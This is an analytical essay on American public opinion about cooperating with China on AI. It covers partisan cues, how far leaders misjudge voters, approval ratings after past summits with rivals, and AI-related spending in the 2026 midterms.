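The larger rise came before Trump's shift, and mostly among people who don't follow him. Between 2024 and July 2025, support for cooperation rose by 19 points among Democrats, to 66%, and by 12 points among independents, to 56%. Only 33% of Republicans supported it. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests that Democrats who had accepted competition with China under Joe Biden disliked Trump's version of it, and had grown more worried about domestic problems such as threats to democracy. It also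 thinks tariffs mattered because they raised prices.

Democrats who dislike a policy because Trump supports it are also following a cue, as they did in Berinsky's experiment. But if that were driving their views, their support for cooperation should have fallen once Trump took it up, and it didn't. In July 2026, 72% of liberal Democrats and 64% of moderate and conservative ones favoured cooperation, so the figure for all Democrats was probably within a few points of the previous year's 66%. The cost of tariffs, or a lasting change in how Democrats see China, is therefore a more convincing explanation than opposition to Trump alone. Younger people are also less hostile to China, as the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (2026) points out, but generations replace each other far too slowly to explain a 13-point rise in a year.

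Republican opinion is harder to explain. In July 2026, 63% of Republicans who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans favoured cooperation. At first sight this counts against cue theory, because Trump's most loyal supporters were less willing than other Republicans to follow him.

However, the theory is about how opinions change, and these figures imply that Republican opinion did. MAGA supporters made up 61% of Republicans, and at most 37% of them favoured cooperation. Among other Republicans, 57% did, which puts support across the whole party at about 44%, up from 33% a year earlier. If each survey included about 600 Republicans, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of more than six points. An 11-point rise among Republicans would also account for most of the four-point rise nationally.

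MAGA Republicans probably moved too. If their support for cooperation had been 37% all along, and they had made up the same share of the party in 2025, only about 27% of other Republicans could have favoured cooperation that year. Other Republicans would then have been more hawkish than MAGA Republicans, and their support would have had to rise by 30 points in a year. It is much more plausible that both groups became more supportive of cooperation from different starting points. Some of the change could also come from people relabelling themselves, for example if China hawks who were disappointed in Trump stopped calling themselves Republicans.

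Trump may well have moved some of his voters, but his influence had limits, and most of the MAGA movement still disagreed with the direction he had taken. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports a poll in which only 42% of Americans said they followed news about relations with China at least somewhat closely, compared with 70% for the economy. Trump also sent mixed signals, because his administration kept restricting technology sales while he praised Xi. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in a survey begun on the last day of Xi's state visit in September, Republicans still wanted the United States to be stronger than China and were uncomfortable with the two being equals.

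### Putting a name on an AI policy

Published experiments that randomly attach a politician's name to an AI policy are hard to find, and there may be none. Zhang and Dafoe's articles ended with quotations from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, but the two men said different things, so the results can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the message. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* has the same problem. The American voters it surveyed agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen, but they may simply have preferred what the pope and the senator said.

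An experiment on trade is a better guide to how party endorsements could affect support for an international agreement. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans about a hypothetical free trade agreement and randomly varied the parties' positions on it. Support fell significantly when people heard that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

Polls can at least show whether voters currently share their leaders' views on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in mid-September whether their priority was safety or innovation, and which they thought was Trump's. Among Republicans, 73% put safety first and 18% put innovation first. But 42% thought Trump put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% weren't sure. So at least 15% of Republicans put safety first and thought Trump put innovation first.

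The Institute for Family Studies reports that Trump voters in Republican states would oppose Republican candidates who pushed to speed up AI. In August 2025, shortly after the White House released a plan that opposed AI regulation, the Program for Public Consultation published its finding of Republican support for regulation.

Republicans may hold these views firmly enough to keep them even if their leaders disagree, or they may not yet have heard what their leaders think. The same September poll favours the second explanation, because 42% of Republicans had no opinion on how Trump was handling AI, while only about 2% of voters had no opinion on how he was handling his job. People who don't know their leader's position could change their views once they learn it.

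### What a campaign could do to a popular agreement

Tariffs on China have already gone from a technical question to a partisan one. In Guisinger and Saunders's 2012 survey, 55% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans who read no expert message wanted tariffs in response to China's currency policy. In 2025, after Trump had made tariffs one of his best-known policies, 14% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and tariffs were already much higher by 2025. But the gap between the parties grew from 13 points to 53, almost entirely because Democratic support fell.

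An AI agreement could divide people in the same way, and the president's signature might start the division. In an invented example, 40 of 100 voters belong to the president's party, 40 to the opposition and 20 to neither.

| Who supports the agreement | Before any campaign | Opposition leaders attack it | Hawks in the president's party attack it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's party (40) | 30 | 30 | 22 |
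| Opposition party (40) | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither (20) | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 75 | 63 | 53 |

The agreement keeps majority support throughout, but some attacks hurt the president more than others. When opposition leaders attack, ten of their own voters turn against the agreement, but hardly any of them had approved of the president. When the president's own side attacks, another eight voters turn against it, and nearly all of them had approved of him. If a quarter of those eight then stop approving, his approval rating falls two points. A president should therefore worry more about critics in his own party than about a larger fall in support for the agreement among opposition voters.

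For a treaty that starts with about 75% support, a fall of 10 to 25 points seems plausible, leaving 50% to 65%, though this estimate is a matter of judgement. Party messages moved opinion on cap and trade by 11 points, and messages about China's currency moved it by as much as 26. In the America's New Majority Project survey, raising the threat from China cut support for AI limits by 16 points. The support that the University of Maryland measured had already survived strong opposing arguments, but those arguments weren't attributed to anyone. In a real campaign, well-known politicians could describe a limit on both countries as a surrender by one of them.

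A campaign like that takes effort, and nobody may bother to mount one against an incident channel. A halt in training large models would be a much better target, because opponents could point to lost income and jobs as well as to China. Guisinger and Saunders warn that publicity can divide people, so a president who promotes an agreement heavily may help opponents turn it into a party issue. Facts are harder to make partisan than endorsements. Baxter-King et al. (2025) found that health information, when it had any effect, moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction by similar amounts. News of a serious AI accident might also affect voters in both parties similarly.

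The danger to Trump would come from Republicans who accused him of going soft on China, which would fit what most MAGA voters already believe. Democratic leaders would find it harder to attack him for cooperating, because about two-thirds of their own voters favour cooperation. They could more easily accuse him of giving away chips or accepting weak inspections. A Democratic president who signed the same agreement would probably face a more united Republican Party, but would have fewer Republican supporters to lose. The Chicago Council's question about cooperation did not mention Trump, so it can't show how many MAGA voters would side with him if a Republican senator attacked an agreement he had signed.

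## Whether leaders misjudge what voters want

A president deciding whether to sign an AI agreement can't know the approval penalty in advance, so the decision depends on what the president thinks voters believe. Political scientists call a belief about other people's beliefs a second-order belief. A leader who misjudges voters might reject an agreement that most of them would have welcomed. Politicians and officials make large mistakes about public opinion, although researchers have mostly measured these mistakes on subjects other than AI. Some of them may also be more reasonable than they look, because a leader can know that most voters support an agreement and still have good reason to fear signing it.

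### Comparing politicians' guesses with polls

Researchers measure misjudgement by asking politicians what share of the public supports a policy, polling the public on the same policy, and subtracting actual support from the politicians' estimate. A negative result means the politicians underestimated support.

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, applied this method to American state politics. In October 2014 they asked state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their district would agree with various statements from a survey of 56,200 Americans. One statement was that the law should require background checks for all gun sales. In the average district, 84.3% of people agreed, but the politicians' average estimate was 48.5%, which was about 36 points too low and just short of a majority.

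| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| Legal status for illegal immigrants with jobs and no felony convictions | 46% | 37% | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Police may question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% | +12 |

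Every error in the table overstated how conservative the public was. So did a smaller error on a seventh policy, religious exemptions from covering birth control. Surveys in 2012 and 2014 drew 3,765 responses and covered nine issues. Across these surveys, Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats also overestimated how conservative their constituents were. So did politicians in very competitive districts, who had the most to lose by misreading voters.

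Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were judging what voters wanted by the people they heard from. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House to express an opinion, and were especially likely to contact Republican members. In earlier field experiments, a few dozen calls from constituents or a single poll of the district changed how some legislators voted.

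An average error can hide mistakes that cancel out. If support is 60% and two politicians guess 40% and 80%, their average guess is right even though each is off by 20 points. Researchers therefore also count how many politicians err in the same direction. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) drew on face-to-face interviews with 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. It found that 81% overestimated how conservative people were. Averaged across issues, the share ranged from 64% in French-speaking Belgium to 92% in Canada.

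On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. The American explanation also fit these countries poorly. People with conservative views on pensions were more likely than those with liberal views to have contacted a politician in the past year, but there was no consistent difference on other subjects. Politicians in very different systems seem to make a similar mistake for reasons that remain unclear.

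People who advise politicians make a different mistake. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, studied unelected elites such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, and found that they tended to assume the public shared their opinions. A re-examination of the study by Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, put the error at about ten percentage points for people with strong views. If 60% of the public supported a policy, a strong supporter would typically guess 70% and a strong opponent 50%. Two advisers who disagree about AI could therefore each sincerely tell a president that the public agreed with them.

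### Mistakes about foreign policy

In *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull and I.M. Destler argued that American policymakers wrongly believed voters had turned isolationist after the Cold War. According to Duck of Minerva's *Why do opinion leaders misjudge public attitudes* (2019), Kull and Destler's explanation was that leaders lacked good polling and listened to the most vocal members of the public. Leaders still make this mistake, even though polls are much easier to find now.

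The best evidence comes from seven pairs of surveys for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs between 2004 and 2024. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare the views of 13,687 ordinary Americans with what 4,852 "opinion leaders" guessed those views were. The leaders included government officials, congressional aides, academics, journalists and people at think tanks and interest groups. They estimated public support for policies such as joining the International Criminal Court, sending weapons to Ukraine and reducing America's commitment to NATO.

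On average, about four in five leaders underestimated public support for engaging with the world, and 93% overestimated support for turning inward. In 2018, 97% of leaders underestimated the share of Americans who wanted their country to take an active part in world affairs, and only 45% realised that this was a majority view. Within government, everyone in the executive branch sample underestimated the share, as did 90% of the congressional sample.

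Kertzer and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how popular a policy was and how popular leaders thought it was. The correlation was 0.06, where 1 would mean that leaders ranked the policies perfectly. It was at least 0.58 in the domestic policy studies used for comparison. The 0.06 comes from 24 estimates that cover only 14 different questions, because the surveys repeated some, so the exact figure could easily change with different questions. The contrast with domestic policy is large, though, and it fits the answers of the state politicians, who underestimated support for most liberal policies but still had a fair idea of which districts were more liberal than others.

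Leaders who supported a policy estimated public support for it about ten points higher than those who opposed it. But even supporters of international engagement underestimated how many people shared their view, so leaders were not just assuming that everybody agreed with them. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the underestimate to a stereotype of the American public as isolationist. People tend to project their opinions onto groups they consider similar to themselves and to rely on stereotypes for groups they consider different. Foreign policy experts tend to think of ordinary voters as different.

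Part of the error probably arises because people are bad at estimating percentages and guess near the middle to be safe. That would make popular policies look less popular and unpopular ones look more popular, and in these surveys the popular policies were mostly the internationalist ones. But caution should not push a guess to the wrong side of 50%, which is where most leaders put support for an active role in the world. Ordinary Americans should have the same difficulty with percentages, yet they guessed better in an experiment in the 2018 surveys.

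In the experiment, 588 leaders and 1,000 members of the public read about an African country that had invaded its neighbour and was killing civilians. Half of each group read that NATO supported military action against the invader, and half read that NATO opposed it. Everyone said whether the United States should send troops and then guessed how many Americans would agree. When NATO supported the intervention, leaders underestimated public support by 43 points and the public by 28. When NATO opposed it, the errors were 28 points for leaders and 13 for the public.

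NATO's endorsement raised public support by 19 points, but the leaders' guesses implied a rise of only four. The endorsement had about the same effect on the leaders' own opinions as on the public's. This fits Joshua Kertzer's broader 2022 argument that elites and ordinary people usually respond to experiments in similar ways. The leaders could have predicted the public's reaction fairly well by assuming it would resemble their own.

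A president might make the same mistake about an AI agreement by assuming that only diplomats care about giving the United Nations a role in it. Gallego and colleagues found that a UN role also appeals to the public.

### Why the case on AI rests on analogy

None of these studies asked leaders to estimate public opinion on AI or China. Some related research measures leaders' own views instead. The Chicago Council has surveyed both leaders and the public about the threat from China, and *Divisions on US-China Policy*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports significant differences between the parties in views of that threat. A gap between leaders' and voters' views would not show that leaders were unaware of it.

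The same is true of *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of elected county, city and township officials. Their support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The survey measured the officials' own attitudes, and few of them will ever have a say in an agreement with China.

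The claim that leaders overestimate the penalty for cooperating with China on AI therefore rests on analogy, and not all the analogies support it. The best support comes from the stereotype that Americans are isolationist, because a leader who believes it will probably underestimate support for a treaty. In the Chicago Council data, leaders underestimated support for working through international institutions or with partners by about eight points more than they did for other policies, although the evidence for this difference is borderline.

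But leaders who hold this stereotype think the public wants to be left alone, not that it wants to beat China. The same leaders also underestimated support for arming Ukraine and for using American troops to stop a genocide. A president who thinks voters are inward-looking might underestimate their enthusiasm for both an AI agreement and an AI race.

If politicians see regulation as liberal and toughness on China as conservative, their tendency to overestimate how conservative voters are would also lead them to underestimate support for an agreement. However, Kertzer and colleagues found no clear link between how conservative a foreign policy was and how badly leaders misjudged support for it. The bias may therefore affect leaders' estimates of public support for domestic AI rules more than their estimates of support for a treaty.

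If leaders mainly project their own views onto voters, the local officials who wanted AI regulation would tend to overestimate public support for it, while Trump, who was reluctant to add guardrails, would tend to underestimate it.

All three patterns concern support for a policy, but leaders could misjudge the penalty for adopting it in a different way. Takei and colleagues' respondents expected a foreign leader to lose 28.6 points of approval for an empty threat, well above the 16 points that Tomz measured in the United States and the 12 that Li and Chen measured in China. The scenarios differed and the respondents were ordinary Americans, so this is only weak evidence that people exaggerate such penalties.

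To test properly whether leaders misjudge voters, researchers would ask congressional aides or White House officials how far a president's approval would fall after the president signed a particular AI agreement, then measure the fall in an experiment. If the officials predicted 12 points and the experiment found four, they would have overestimated the penalty by eight. Researchers currently have neither the officials' predictions nor the experimental result.

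### The case that leaders are right to worry

A politician who says that 48% of constituents support background checks is wrong about the percentage but may be right that voting for the checks is politically dangerous, because opponents of gun control are well organised and some of them will vote on that issue alone. An AI agreement could create the same problem. If 75 of 100 voters support the agreement and 25 oppose it, but it leads one supporter to switch to the president's party and three opponents to switch away, the president loses a net two votes. Even a perfectly accurate poll of support for the agreement would not have shown that risk.

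The studies of state politicians can't rule this out, because their questions were about everybody in the district. Broockman and Skovron point out that they could also have asked about fellow partisans or the people who care most about an issue, and encourage other researchers to do so. A legislator who has to win a Republican primary may reasonably pay more attention to a few thousand committed Republicans than to the average resident, and may be thinking of those Republicans when answering a survey question about what "people" in the district think.

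Some evidence counts against this defence. Pilet and colleagues asked politicians about their own party's voters as well as the wider public, and the politicians overestimated how conservative both groups were, though by slightly less for their own voters. In the NATO experiment, Kertzer and colleagues looked for a section of the public whose views matched the leaders' guesses and couldn't find one. Leaders are presumably more likely to hear from people who are interested in politics and know a lot about it. Those people responded to NATO's endorsement more strongly than others did, so leaders who had them in mind should have expected a bigger effect.

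These results make it hard to believe that leaders are accurately describing some important group of voters. They don't show how many people in that group would change their vote, and they don't cover donors, who might stop giving money to a president who limited their companies' AI models. It's also unclear whether voters who fear AI care more about the issue than those determined to stay ahead of China, because polls mostly measure how many people are on each side.

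A leader may also be predicting what voters will believe after a campaign. If an agreement polls at 75% today, a president who guesses 55% is 20 points too low. But opponents could plausibly reduce support to between 50% and 65%, so the same guess might be about right by the next election. Politicians who have faced attack ads have good reason to discount support that nobody has yet tried to weaken. This explanation is more plausible for AI treaties than for same-sex marriage or gun control, because most people had made up their minds on those issues years before Broockman and Skovron ran their survey.

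Elizabeth Saunders makes a more radical argument in *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a book about how democracies decide on war and peace. She argues that other members of the elite, such as legislators, military leaders and senior officials, constrain a president most. They can block a policy, demand concessions for supporting it, or tell the public that the president has made a mistake. Obama's nuclear treaty with Russia fits her argument. The opposition that proved so expensive came from senators, so knowing exactly what voters thought would have saved him very little.

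If Saunders is right, a president who fears the reaction to an AI agreement may be accurately predicting Washington's reaction but describing it as the voters'. However, leaders can also misjudge other insiders. In the NATO experiment, leaders underestimated support for the endorsed intervention among foreign policy experts and decision-makers by 19 points.

The views of Washington's foreign policy professionals on China may be especially easy to misread. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals, mostly from think tanks and universities, and interviewed 55 people in the field. After an adjustment for the small number of Republicans in the sample, about 78% agreed that the United States should cooperate with China on issues of shared concern. Yet 22% said they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China,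 usually hawkish ones. Some interviewees said they framed their recommendations in terms of threats because this made their advice more persuasive. One called the result "hawkflation", meaning that people seem more hawkish than they are.

The survey tested this with an experiment in which half the professionals answered anonymously and half had to give the researchers their names. Giving a name made little difference overall, but it led to more hawkish answers among those who had reported social pressure. Only 108 people had reported such pressure and the comparison was exploratory, so the experiment needs repeating. Just 6% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who felt strongly about pressure may have been more likely to take part.

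A president surrounded by such advisers could overestimate how many insiders would fight an AI agreement. An adviser who privately likes the agreement but attacks it in public still does the president as much harm as a sincere hawk. But some of these critics might change sides once supporting the agreement looked safe for their careers.

Voters probably matter to elected leaders more than the strongest version of Saunders's argument implies. In a study published in 2020, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave members of the Israeli parliament a hypothetical security crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they went against public opinion. This evidence is unusually direct because the participants were real politicians,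 not students or think-tank staff. The finding also makes misjudging public opinion a more serious problem, because politicians who act on what they think voters want will sometimes act on mistaken beliefs.

The legislators had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them about the public. A president deciding on an AI agreement would have conflicting polls, many from campaign groups, and advisers who each believed that the country agreed with them. The president would also be tempted toward caution, because signing an agreement that voters turned out to hate could damage the presidency, whereas few voters would ever hear about a popular agreement that the president had quietly turned down.

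A president who refuses to sign an agreement also never learns whether he misjudged how voters would react. The Clinton administration made a similar choice in 1993, when it decided to withdraw from Somalia after 18 American soldiers died in the battle later known as Black Hawk Down. Cori Dauber argued in a 2001 study that officials chose to withdraw because they presumed the public would turn against the mission, while polls at the time showed Americans far more willing to continue than the White House assumed. Because the troops left, nobody found out whether that support would have lasted.

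## Approval and elections after leaders cooperated with a rival

Pollsters have recorded how approval changed for many leaders who cooperated with a rival. Three American presidents saw little change in their ratings after famous agreements with Beijing or Moscow. A fourth, Gerald Ford, nearly lost his party's nomination over his dealings with the Soviet Union. The AI commitments of 2026 are too recent and modest to add much evidence, although an American election took place less than six weeks after the first one.

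### Why real cases are hard to read

Leaders are more likely to cooperate with a rival when they expect to survive it politically. Suppose a rival offers deals to ten leaders, and signing would lower approval by 2 points for five of them and by 12 points for the other five. If the leaders can roughly foresee this, only the first five will sign. A historian who studies the signed deals will find an average penalty of 2 points, although the average for all ten leaders would have been 7.

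Some leaders may cooperate with a rival because they are already unpopular. A president with a very low approval rating has good reason to want a historic summit. Very low ratings often recover a little anyway, so people can wrongly credit the summit for the rise.

Other events and chance also move approval ratings from one poll to the next. Gallup typically interviewed about 1,500 people per presidential approval poll in the 1970s and 1980s. With samples of that size, a change of up to about 3.5 points between two polls could be due to chance.

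### Nixon, Carter and Reagan

The table gives Gallup's ratings, which may differ by a point between published versions. The 1987 INF treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

| Event | Approval before | Approval after | Next presidential election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon visits China, February 1972 | 53%, early February | 56%, early March | Nixon won 49 states |
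| Carter signs SALT II, June 1979 | 29%, early June | 29%, late June | Carter lost 44 states |
| Reagan signs the INF treaty, December 1987 | 49%, early December | 49%, late January | Reagan's vice president, George H. W. Bush, won 40 states |

Nixon's three-point rise could be chance, and his rating had already been going up since January, but there is no sign of a penalty. John Ashbrook, a conservative congressman from Ohio, ran against him in the Republican primaries, partly because of the opening to China, and won only about 10% of the vote in his better states. In November Nixon faced George McGovern, who was far more dovish, so voters who thought Nixon had gone soft on communism had no major-party candidate to switch to.

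Carter signed SALT II during a petrol shortage, when his approval rating was 29%. It had little room to fall, and his remaining supporters were probably the people least likely to object to arms control.

Carter's later approval ratings show how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In early January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to put off its vote on the SALT II treaty. Cooperation with Moscow looked especially foolish then, yet his approval was in the mid-50s, nearly twice what it had been in June 1979. Americans had rallied behind him after Iranian militants took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. Someone who knew only the dates of the treaty and the ratings would wrongly conclude that the failed agreement had made him more popular. By the election that November, the rally was long over, inflation was above 10% and the hostages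 were still in Iran. Reagan had attacked SALT II during the campaign, but nobody can say how many votes that won him.

Reagan's arms treaty with the Soviet Union infuriated some conservatives. One of them, Howard Phillips, called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". Reagan's approval rating didn't change after the treaty. It had fallen a year earlier, when the public learned that his administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran.

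Reagan, like Trump now, couldn't run again, so any electoral penalty would have fallen on Bush, who supported the INF treaty with Moscow from the start. Of his five main rivals for the 1988 Republican nomination, four opposed it and the fifth, Senator Bob Dole, took weeks to endorse it. Before the New Hampshire primary, Bush attacked Dole for this delay in a television advertisement that accused him of straddling the issue. The advertisement also attacked Dole over taxes, which probably mattered more to the result.

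### The price Ford paid

In August 1975 Ford signed the Helsinki Accords with the Soviet Union and 33 other countries. The accords accepted Europe's existing borders, and the Soviet government promised to respect human rights. Critics in both parties said Ford had endorsed Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

Reagan challenged Ford for the 1976 Republican nomination and campaigned against détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow that Ford had inherited from Nixon. In March, Ford announced that he would stop using the word. Reagan won the North Carolina primary later that month but narrowly lost the nomination, by 1,187 delegates to 1,070. Ford's supporters let the party adopt a platform that criticised his foreign policy, and Ford put off talks on SALT II until after the election.

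The subject hurt Ford again in October, when a journalist raised the Helsinki Accords in a televised debate. Ford replied that there was no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, and then spent days trying to explain what he had meant. He lost to Carter by two percentage points.

Ford was an unusually weak president. He had never won a national election, he had pardoned Nixon, and the economy had just come out of a deep recession. Reagan also attacked him over plans to give up control of the Panama Canal. Détente was therefore one of several causes of his trouble, but it clearly limited what he felt able to do. It was so dangerous for him because a well-known rival in his own party was willing to run against it, whereas Nixon had faced only the lesser-known Ashbrook.

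Opponents can also punish a leader outside elections. Egyptian Islamists murdered Anwar Sadat in 1981, two years after he made peace with Israel, and an Israeli extremist murdered Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 because of his agreements with the Palestinians. These killings don't show what most Egyptians or Israelis thought. They also followed disputes over land and religion, and rules for testing AI models will probably never arouse such strong feelings.

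### Trump's approval after the 2026 summits

There was some reason to expect a friendlier China policy to help Trump. *Trump's China cacophony not music to American ears* (Miller, 2026) reports that before Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Americans had consistently disapproved of Trump's aggressive approach and wanted more engagement. Miller thought the change of course might be enough to win them over.

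Trump's overall approval, however, reached a new low in net terms (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove), according to a YouGov survey of 1,623 US citizens for The Economist (*Trump approval, summit in China, outages, measles, Grand Theft Auto, Thanksgiving*, 2026). The survey ran from November 20 to 23, just after the Shenzhen summit. A quarter of his 2024 voters did not approve of how he was doing his job.

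Trump's overall approval rating can't show whether cooperating with China at the summit raised or lowered his support by a point. In a survey on November 9–11, before the summit, YouGov had already found approval of his handling of his job, the economy, foreign policy and crime at or near record lows. His party had just lost both houses of Congress. The share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue had reached a new high in October, and in November the country was also dealing with air traffic outages and arguing over the war in Iran.

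In the November survey, YouGov also asked whether people approved of Trump meeting Xi and Vladimir Putin, which country had benefited most, and whether they would support an agreement between the United States, Russia and China to reduce nuclear weapons. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that opinion of the meeting was split. Opinion of China was more lopsided in the same survey, with 28% calling it an enemy of the United States and 32% calling it unfriendly, while 17% called it friendly and 4% an ally.

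Putin's presence makes even that question hard to use. Many Americans already thought he had gained more than Trump from their 2025 summit. In a later YouGov poll, 33% said Putin had got more out of it, 9% said Trump had, and 23% said they had gained equally. After Shenzhen, the former US ambassador to Russia Michael McFaul (2026), in *Putin Got What He Wanted in China. What Did America Get?*, called Putin the meeting's main beneficiary and wrote that it had produced nothing good for American interests. Someone who agreed with McFaul would have told YouGov they disapproved of the meeting, whatever they thought about China or AI.

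Other complaints were about what Trump left unsaid. Newsweek's *Poll of the day* (2026) said he had declined to raise alleged espionage involving the chip company Nvidia, or China's support for Iran and Russia. Newsweek invited readers to vote on whether this approach served America's interests, but the poll can't measure public opinion because it only counts people who choose to take part.

No published poll appears to have asked Americans about the understanding on military AI. The question about nuclear weapons is the closest substitute because it concerns limits on all of the same rivals. But Americans have heard presidents defend nuclear treaties for more than fifty years, and many would first need to be told what an AI understanding is.

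### Trump's handling of AI

Polls on Trump's handling of AI are a little more useful, because they leave out Iran and food prices. In an AP-NORC poll that began during Xi's state visit in September, 31% of adults approved and 67% disapproved. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early November, 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

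Approval and disapproval are both lower in the second poll because 18% of its respondents picked neither answer, compared with 2% in the first. Among people who picked one, 32% approved in both September and November. The polls used different samples, so they could miss a small change, but they give no evidence that September's dialogue and incident channel hurt or helped him on the subject.

Most voters had probably heard more about Trump's domestic AI policy than about his talks with Xi. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. He also announced voluntary safeguards with technology companies and called them "morally binding". People who thought this policy too weak would have disapproved of his record on AI whether or not he had talked to Xi.

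### How much AI mattered in the midterms

On election day, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the midterms as the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. The results can be read in many ways. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in June, Fortune (2026) had reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue.

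AI may have become more important to voters between June and November, but the two surveys also measured different things. In a ranking, voters have to put one issue above another. But they can call ten issues a major factor, so the 56% doesn't mean that AI outweighed prices or immigration for most voters. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their effects on towns and electricity bills.

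Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That is the most sensible reading, because the Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in states such as Kansas and South Carolina, and a swing that large and widespread needs a bigger cause than AI.

The ballot measures are the only case in which voters judged something close to AI itself. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local votes across ten states, according to Gage. Blocking a data centre slows American AI slightly and doesn't slow China's, so these voters weren't willing to accept every drawback of staying ahead. But a company that can't build in one county can try the next, and few people deciding on a site near their home were probably thinking about competition with China.

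Many voters opposed the technology as well as the buildings. Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and found that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

### Money for and against AI rules

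Groups with a position on AI spent $72 million to $79 million on congressional races, depending on the tracker. How these groups fared matters to a president considering an AI agreement, because the president might fear a well-funded campaign against it.

| Campaign groups | What they want | Main backers | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Lost every competitive race it entered, won in safe seats |
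| Public First | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make the AI industry's money a political liability | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This was the most it spent on a competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Hashim counts the race as the only competitive one the network entered, while Gage counts three, all of which it lost.

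A candidate's party explains most of these results, so they are weak evidence that voters rewarded safety and punished the industry. Public First supported candidates from both parties who favoured AI rules. Gage lists four of its Democrats, all of whom won, and five of its Republicans, four of whom lost. If voters had been rewarding support for AI rules, those Republicans should have done better. The perfect record of the two groups that attacked industry allies is less impressive because nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The total of 11 targets counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him.

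A party primary removes that problem, because every candidate belongs to the same party. The most expensive fight over AI was in June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for the policy.

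The industry's money did not deliver competitive seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the industry's groups were changing tactics as they faced opposition from both parties. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear these groups less from now on. A president might too, though Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. A treaty that capped the size of its donors' models would give those donors a much stronger reason to spend than a state safety law did.

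### An attack that nobody seems to have made

Leading the Future's industry backers believe that regulation helps China, according to Gage, and the same claim reduced support for AI limits in polls. But they used it to argue against American rules, and the fights that drew the most attention were about data centres and who was paying for the advertisements.

No candidate seems to have been attacked for favouring cooperation with China on AI. This is weak evidence that such an attack would fail, because few candidates had much reason to try one. A Republican president had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, so Republican candidates would have been criticising their own leader five weeks before the election. Democratic candidates would have been criticising a policy that most of their voters liked. The September commitments were also too modest to give opponents much to criticise,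 and the understanding on military AI came two weeks after the vote.

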